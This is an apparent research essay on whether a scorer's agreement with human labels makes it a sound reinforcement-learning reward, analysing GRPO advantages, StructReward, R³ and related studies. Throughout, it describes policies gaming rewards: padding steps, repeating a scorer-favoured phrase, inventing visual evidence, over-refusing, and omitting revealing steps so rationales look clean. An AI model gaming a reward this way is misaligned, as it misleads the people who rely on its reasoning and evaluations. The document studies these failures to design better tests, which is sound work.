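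## Whether agreement shows that a scorer is fit to be a training reward

A training reward changes what the policy writes, so the rationales that matter most do not exist yet when researchers test the scorer. Some researchers still treat good agreement with human labels as enough. In *R³*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used grades from a model judge to train a model that steers a robot. The judge had a kappa of 0.84 with human labels, and they concluded that their reward was reliable.

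Going from "agrees with people" to "good reward" takes four premises:

1. The human labels capture what training should improve.
2. The scorer puts answers to the same question in the right order.
3. The tested rationales resemble the ones the policy will write during training.
4. The scorer's errors are not ones the policy can learn to exploit.

A scorer can have a high kappa when any of these is false.

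### What a policy would learn from the labels themselves

Suppose a scorer matched the human labels on every step, and training rewarded each solution for its share of correct steps. If the misread solution to the area problem were written as two steps, the misreading and the multiplication, its reward would depend on the labelling guidelines. The reward would be 1/2 if annotators judged each step on its own, because only the misreading is wrong, and 0 if they also counted inherited errors.

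Human labels also don't determine how a reward should treat neutral steps, such as "Let me look at the figure carefully." The macro F1 on VisualProcessBench excludes these steps, but in training the policy controls how many it writes. If the reward is the average step score, the policy can learn to add the kind of padding that got a wrong answer selected in the best-of-N example.

One defence against padding is to base the reward on the lowest step score, which extra steps cannot raise. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a method called PURE that does this to suppress reward hacking, where a policy raises its reward without doing the task better.

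Many PRMs learn from automatic labels based on sampled continuations, or rollouts. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that such labels can drift from the correctness of the steps. *ProcessThinker* (2026) uses a rollout-based process reward to train multimodal models directly. For a developer who only wants more right answers, the drift may be harmless, since a mistake that the policy usually recovers from has little effect on accuracy. It is a problem for anyone who wants people to be able to rely on the rationale. A scorer's agreement with human labels is more relevant to making rationales reliable than to getting more right answers.

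### StructReward and the strip solution

StructReward, the method of Li, Sun and Zhao, can rank sound answers to the same question in the wrong order. For each problem, they choose one solution from VisualPRM's training data and keep only the steps labelled "correct" as the reference. Those labels are automatic, so the reference may include a false step that a model could recover from.

The policy has to number its steps, put a result in a box in each one and state its final answer separately. Fixed rules then compare the boxed results with the reference results, allowing for different ways of writing the same number or expression. The matches must follow the order of the reference, and each reference result can match only once. The reward depends on four quantities:

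- F is 1 if the response has the required format, and otherwise 0.
- A is 1 if the final answer is right, and otherwise 0.
- M is the share of the policy's steps whose results match the reference.
- C is 1 if the last boxed result agrees with the stated final answer, and otherwise 0.

reward = 0.10 × F + 0.25 × A + 0.75 × A × M × (1 + 0.15 × C)

The reward multiplies the matching term by A, so a wrong answer earns nothing for its matching steps and gets 0.10 if it has the right format. A right answer with the right format and a consistent ending gets 0.35 + 0.8625 × M.

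| Solution to the area problem | M | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Whole minus corner (24, 4, 20) | 3/3 | 1.2125 |
| Corner first (4, 24, 20) | 2/3 | 0.9250 |
| Two strips (12, 8, 20) | 1/3 | 0.6375 |
| Misread as 5 by 4, in one step (20) | 1/1 | 1.2125 |
| Missing corner overlooked (24) | no effect | 0.1000 |

The strip solution earns about half as much as the reference route, while the misreading earns full marks, because M is a share of the steps the policy wrote, not of the steps in the reference. Li, Sun and Zhao chose this measure so that adding irrelevant steps would not raise the reward, but leaving out steps that don't match raises it. Their format rule sets no minimum number of steps. The starting model learned from solutions with 3 to 12 steps, so the penalty for moving away from it discourages this shortcut, but the penalty's weight is only 0.001.

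Li, Sun and Zhao call the reward "conservative" and concede that valid alternatives may get incomplete credit. But GRPO uses only the differences between rewards within a group, so incomplete credit can reinforce a valid alternative or penalize it, depending on the other rewards in its group.

### Why the penalty depends on the other answers

GRPO converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward - group mean) / group standard deviation

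Training favours answers with a positive advantage. StructReward samples eight answers per problem. Suppose two of them use the strips and get 0.6375 each.

| The other six answers | Group mean | Advantage of each strip solution |
|---|---|---|
| All follow the reference | 1.069 | -1.73 |
| Three follow the reference, three are wrong | 0.652 | -0.03 |
| All are wrong | 0.234 | +1.73 |

These figures use the population standard deviation. With the sample standard deviation, 1.73 becomes 1.62.

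The strip solution gets the same reward in every row. That reward is the highest in a group with six wrong answers, so training makes the strips more likely. It is the lowest in a group with six reference solutions, so training makes the strips less likely, although nothing is wrong with them. People would give all eight answers in that second group the same grade, and the policy would learn nothing from it.

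The harm will therefore tend to grow as the policy improves. While the policy gets most answers to a problem wrong, StructReward encourages any route that reaches the right one. Once most answers are right and follow the reference, it starts to train out the other routes. Accuracy on that problem may not fall, but the policy could later do worse on a figure that is easy to cut into strips and awkward to complete to a rectangle.

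Giving the strips more partial credit wouldn't help in the first row. Raising their reward from 0.6375 to 1.20 would leave their advantage at -1.73, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the gap. Li, Sun and Zhao skip a group only if its standard deviation is below 0.0001. Wu and colleagues use Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Under that rule, the same increase in reward would change the strips' advantage from -0.43 to -0.01.

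A single flawed answer can gain even more than the reference solutions do. If seven answers use the strips and one misreads the figure in a single step, the flawed answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each strip solution gets -0.38. The false penalty rate would count these strip solutions the same as those grouped with six wrong answers, although training treats the two in opposite ways.

Training with the complete StructReward method raised the average over four benchmarks from 50.8 to 54.4 for a 2-billion-parameter model, from 60.3 to 64.4 for a 4-billion one, and from 66.2 to 70.6 for an 8-billion one. But the method also includes supervised training on 5,000 solutions, and it trains the model to judge its own answers and to find an error that a stronger model has planted.

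The ablations remove one of the two kinds of practice at a time, which lowers the score by 0.9 and 1.4 points. None removes the matching term while keeping the answer reward, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from rewarding steps. Li, Sun and Zhao acknowledge that their main results don't isolate the effect of each reward component. They also report single results without confidence intervals.

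### What 100 responses can show

In *R³*, the policy looks at coloured blocks on a table, writes its reasoning and gives a short instruction, such as moving the blue cube to the right. A second model, which stays fixed during training, moves the robot. The judge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, compares the policy's instruction with one from an expert, which in this experiment was Gemini 3 Flash. The judge scores the policy's instruction 1 if it is the same as the expert's, 0.5 if only an adverb such as "slightly" differs, 0.25 if it is different but would have the same outcome, and 0 otherwise. Responses shorter than 80 words lose marks.

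For the human check, Wu and colleagues had the starting model respond to 100 prompts kept out of training. Three people scored the responses, and the judge matched the majority on 90 of them. Individual annotators matched the majority on 94.7 on average (kappa 0.91), though this comparison favours them because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. Two other judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as well.

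All ten of the judge's mismatches were between scores of 0 and 0.25. Dr. GRPO doesn't magnify such small errors, so this is good evidence that the judge applied the scoring rules much as people did. With 100 responses, the 95% interval for agreement runs from roughly 83% to 95%.

However, the check does not cover the reasoning. According to the main text, the reward also depends on whether the reasoning explains the instruction, but the published formula contains only the instruction score and the length penalty. The judge's prompt doesn't mention the reasoning either. The kappa of 0.84 is therefore evidence about matching instructions and doesn't show whether the judge can grade reasoning.

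Agreement is also weak evidence that the judge scores valid alternatives correctly. The judge's rules give 0 to an instruction that moves a different block than the expert did, even if moving that block first would work just as well. People who follow the same rules also give it 0, so they agree with the judge.

The responses changed during training too. Wu and colleagues compared the reasoning of different versions of the model on 30 scenes.

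| | Starting model | After all training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in the required format | 19 | 30 |
| Responses that invent objects | 3 | 0 |
| Responses with first-person planning | 11 | 23 |
| Average length in characters | 1,079 | 696 |

Some of the starting model's instructions were malformed or missing, and a judge and a person can easily agree that those deserve 0. The sample of 100 may therefore have been easier to score than later responses. In a published example of forming a V with the blocks, the trained model mostly names positions on the board, whereas the expert used more varied instructions. The judge and the people disagreed over whether two differently worded instructions have the same outcome.

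Labelling responses from later checkpoints would show whether the scorer still agrees with people as training changes the model. People could score 100 responses from each of several points in training, in mixed order and without knowing which version of the model wrote them. If agreement held up, the case for using the scorer as a reward would be much stronger. A sample from the starting model can easily miss a problem that training later magnifies. If a habit appears in 1% of the starting model's responses, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it.

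Even perfect agreement would not have revealed one shortcut that Wu and colleagues found. In early experiments, the policy often learned to repeat its previous instruction. The expert often did the same, so the judge was not wrong to reward these matches. The researchers fixed the problem by removing repeated steps from the training data.

The best evidence for the reward is task success, which the experiment measures from the blocks' final positions, without using the judge. Reinforcement learning alone raised the starting model's success at clearing a quarter of the board from 49% to 86%, and at forming a V from 21% to 37%. But success at forming diagonal lines, a task left out of training, fell from 35% to 26%.

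The starting model had been slightly better at diagonal lines than the expert, which succeeded 30% of the time. Wu and colleagues explain that the two preferred different kinds of instructions for these lines, and that training shifted the policy towards behaviour that lowered its performance. This looks like a real example of what could happen to the strip solution, where rewarding a match to a reference weakens a method that worked better.

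### Errors that cancel out and errors that spread

A scorer with a kappa of 0 can be as good a training reward as one that matches every human label. Suppose a PRM gives every correct step 0.7 and every incorrect step 0.3, so that a cut-off of 0.5 reproduces the human labels exactly. If 0.3 is subtracted from every score, all steps fall below the cut-off, and on VisualProcessBench agreement drops to 32% and kappa to 0. But if the reward is the average step score, each answer's reward and the group mean both fall by 0.3, so the advantages stay the same and the policy learns the same things.

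This works only if the offset applies to every answer in the group. In StructReward, the matching term counts only for right answers, so an offset in that term would narrow the gap in reward between right and wrong answers.

The opposite case, a scorer that agrees closely with human labels but is unfit as a reward, is more dangerous. Suppose another scorer matches every human label except that it accepts any step containing the words "as the figure clearly shows". If these words occur in 1% of VisualProcessBench's 24,276 non-neutral steps, and those steps are incorrect as often as the rest, the scorer wrongly accepts 77 steps and its kappa is 0.99.

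Suppose also that 1% of the policy's responses use the phrase in every step. About 8% of groups of eight will contain at least one such response. If the other responses in the group have faults, that response gets the highest step score whether or not it is sound, and GRPO makes the phrase more likely. Once the policy uses the phrase in every step, the scorer accepts every step. Its kappa on the policy's new rationales is then 0, although the scorer has not changed.

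| | Kappa on existing rationales | Effect of training with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Every score 0.3 too low | 0 | the same as with correct scores |
| Accepts any step with a certain phrase | 0.99 | the policy can learn to use the phrase |

The phrase is invented, but real scorers also make systematic errors. Wang, Guan and colleagues describe multimodal PRMs rewarding steps based on things that aren't in the picture and penalising correct statements about it. A policy that can't read a figure well could learn to invent details that such a PRM rewards.

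Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed exploitation of this sort during training in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. Their models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the structure of the response and strongly favoured refusals. Another added points for keywords from a reference answer, and a third also used keywords to check for visual evidence. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged how many responses exploited the reward. The table shows the results for their 2-billion-parameter model.

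| Reward | Clear cases | Ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| With answer keywords | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| With answer and evidence keywords | 27.7% | 36.7% |

Checking for evidence made exploitation more common, especially in ambiguous cases. A policy can learn to mention objects without looking for them. Yao and colleagues report that, on chart questions, a model judge that checked the meaning of the evidence reduced exploitation. Their verdicts come from a model rather than people, so the exact rates are uncertain.

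Some responses earned more reward than the starting model's response to the same question. With the first two rewards, exploitation in clear cases was more common among these apparent improvements than among responses overall, for both the smallest and the largest model.

The training algorithm also affects how much a model exploits a reward. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and -1 for anything else. Models trained with GRPO exploited this reward in 48% to 53% of responses. The rate was 67% to 68% with RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers. Both algorithms used the same reward, so no test of the scorer alone could have predicted the difference.

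### What happened when researchers trained on step scores

The direct test would be to train copies of the same policy with scorers that differ in their measured agreement with human step labels. No published multimodal experiment seems to have done this, although step-wise training dates back to at least *R1-VL* (2025), which treats each reasoning step as one action in a form of GRPO. Existing experiments compare different kinds of reward or different ways of using one scorer.

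*Genesis* (2026) has the control that StructReward lacks. It trains a 32-billion-parameter model once with a reward for right answers and once with that reward plus grades for the reasoning, using the same data, optimiser and amount of computation. A model judge grades the steps for logic, completeness and consistency with each other.

| Benchmark | Answer reward | With reasoning grades |
|---|---|---|
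| LogicVista | 66.2 | 68.5 |
| ZeroBench subquestions | 28.4 | 29.9 |
| EMMA | 45.2 | 46.5 |
| MMMU | 75.2 | 75.4 |
| MathVista | 82.2 | 82.4 |
| MMMU-Pro | 66.4 | 66.5 |

The reasoning grades helped a little on the first three benchmarks and hardly at all on the others. On a seventh, the main ZeroBench questions, both models scored 3. The comparison has no confidence intervals, so some of the gains may be due to chance. Still, the grades were apparently useful even though the paper acknowledges that its judge may be noisy.

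The grade for completeness depends on how well the steps align with a reference chain, so the strip solution could lose marks here too. *Genesis* also reports that training the model to imitate written chains before reinforcement learning hurt its results on mathematics-heavy benchmarks. The paper attributes this to imitation leaving the model less free to find other valid derivations. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

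Even a crude scorer can improve a model's responses when used as a reward. In the study by Yao and colleagues, the reward with answer keywords raised average response quality at all four model sizes, by between 0.01 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, even though the 2-billion-parameter model exploited it in about a quarter of its responses. Requiring near-human agreement would probably rule out some useful rewards.

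The length of training can matter as much as the quality of the scorer. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter agent for 50 updates to edit film trailers. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded each of the agent's turns, but the outcome reward for the finished work did not use that model. With outcome rewards alone, the average score rose from 0.284 to 0.413.

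At first, adding the turn grades improved the agent's tool use and encouraged it to inspect the footage. Later, the agent reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls. Its turn grades kept rising while it completed fewer tasks and its final scores fell. On three of the four task types, it finished below the agent trained on outcomes alone.

The researchers then reduced the weight of the turn grades to zero between updates 20 and 30. The agent trained this way scored 0.447, the best overall result. Most of the benefit came from the longest tasks, where it scored 0.293, compared with 0.201 with outcome rewards alone. Both experiments used the same judge, so its agreement with people on a fixed test set could not explain why one agent did better. However, editing a trailer takes many more turns than solving a geometry problem takes steps, so the timing of this reduction would not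 carry over.

Researchers who study text-only reasoning call this pattern over-optimisation, and Zhao, Cao and Hu cite work on it and related problems from as early as 2022. They also cite a 2025 proof by Sullivan and Koller that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with an outcome reward already contains an implicit process reward. This may be one reason explicit step grades sometimes add so little.

*ReCode* (2025), which covers text-only code generation, takes a precaution similar to StructReward's. It rewards good reasoning only when the program works, so the policy can't make up for broken code with attractive reasoning. The reasoning grade also lets the policy keep learning when every answer in a group is right and the outcome reward alone would make all the advantages zero. But in the area problem, StructReward penalizes the strips in just this kind of group.

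A scorer's grades also need enough spread. Suppose one scorer gives sound answers 0.52 and flawed ones 0.48, while another gives them 0.90 and 0.10. Both match people perfectly with a cut-off of 0.5, so agreement statistics that use that cut-off don't distinguish them. If the grade is the whole reward, standard GRPO produces the same advantages from both scorers, but under Dr. GRPO the first scorer's advantages are a twentieth as large. The first scorer's grades would also have little influence in a reward that adds them to a much larger bonus for the right answer.

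Some researchers check for exploitation by watching the scorer's own output. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) introduces Perceval, which reduces the advantage of only the words it identifies as part of a hallucination, instead of lowering the grade of the whole response. The curve that the researchers tracked during training fell and then levelled off. They interpret the fall as fewer hallucinations and the levelling off as a sign that the policy was not exploiting the scorer. A policy that had learned to word some of its misreadings in ways that Perceval misses could produce the same curve. People would have to label responses from before and after training to tell the difference.

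### Whether the answer came from the written reasoning

Human step labels record whether the written steps are right, but a model may not have used those steps to reach its answer. It might recognise a familiar figure, settle on 20 and then write the subtraction, and every step would still deserve the label "correct". Li, Sun and Zhao similarly note that their consistency term checks that the last step agrees with the final answer, and that this agreement is not evidence that the reasoning is faithful.

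Wu and colleagues cut their trained model's reasoning short to see whether the result changed. The table shows how often the model succeeded at two of the tasks.

| Reasoning allowed | Forming a V | Clearing half the board |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 69.2% | 74.5% |
| First 100 tokens | 59.4% | 73.4% |
| First 50 tokens | 26.6% | 73.8% |
| None | 20.3% | 76.0% |

The reasoning clearly mattered for the V, but there is no sign that it helped the model clear half the board. Part of the drop on the V may instead have occurred because training had accustomed the model to reasoning before every instruction. The test shows only that the text affected the model's choice, not that it accurately describes how the model made that choice.

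Rewarding the wording of a rationale could make it less informative. Before training, a policy that misreads the notched figure might write "The figure is a 5 by 4 rectangle," and a reader can spot the mistake. If a scorer penalises that sentence, the policy could learn to look for the missing corner, or it could learn to omit the sentence and write only "The area is 20." Omitting the sentence is easier and would earn the maximum score under StructReward's formula. The policy would be no better at reading the figure, and the reader could no longer see where it went wrong.

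Yao and colleagues illustrate a worse result with a chart question that the policy answers correctly but with made-up visual evidence. Someone who used such rationales to check the model would be misled by the part of the text that the reward was supposed to improve.

### Measurements for a fitness test

To test whether a scorer is fit to be a training reward, researchers should compare it with people on the advantages that training uses. They could have people grade all eight answers in each of 200 groups, compute one set of advantages from the human grades and another from the scorer's, and report how often the scorer would push an answer in the wrong direction. They should keep the groups in which people give every answer the same grade, because any nonzero advantage computed from the scorer's grades there is an error in training. A rank correlation has to leave these groups out.

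Labeling these 1,600 answers once would cost around $800 at VisualProcessBench's rate of about 50 cents per solution. A second set of labels would double the cost but show how closely annotators agree. The annotators should also record which route each valid solution takes, as in the re-annotation study described earlier.

The remaining measurements have to follow the policy as it changes:

1. **Repeat the labelling during training.** People label random samples from the start, the middle and the end, and a separate sample of the responses with the highest rewards. If 100 random responses show no exploitation, its true rate could still be as high as 3%.
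2. **Check the responses that gained reward.** Yao and colleagues' comparison with the starting model works for this, but with people in place of the model that judged exploitation.
3. **Try to break the scorer before the main run.** Researchers train a small policy on the scorer's grades alone, or sample several hundred answers per question, and have people label the answers with the highest scores. This should expose some of the easier exploits cheaply.
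4. **Shorten the rationales.** If accuracy stays the same when researchers remove more and more of the reasoning, a better step score is weak evidence that the model solves problems in a better way.

Finally, researchers need matched training runs, each repeated with several random seeds. One run would use only the answer reward, and a second would add the scorer's grades. A third would also add the grades, but only after shuffling them among the correct responses to each question, which keeps their spread but removes their connection with the reasoning. If the second run does no better than the third, the policy is not learning anything about its steps from the grades.

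Repeating the second run with two or three scorers that have different, known levels of agreement would show how much agreement matters for that policy. People who have not seen the scorer's grades should judge the final rationales, and the test set should include problems where the usual route is not the easiest.
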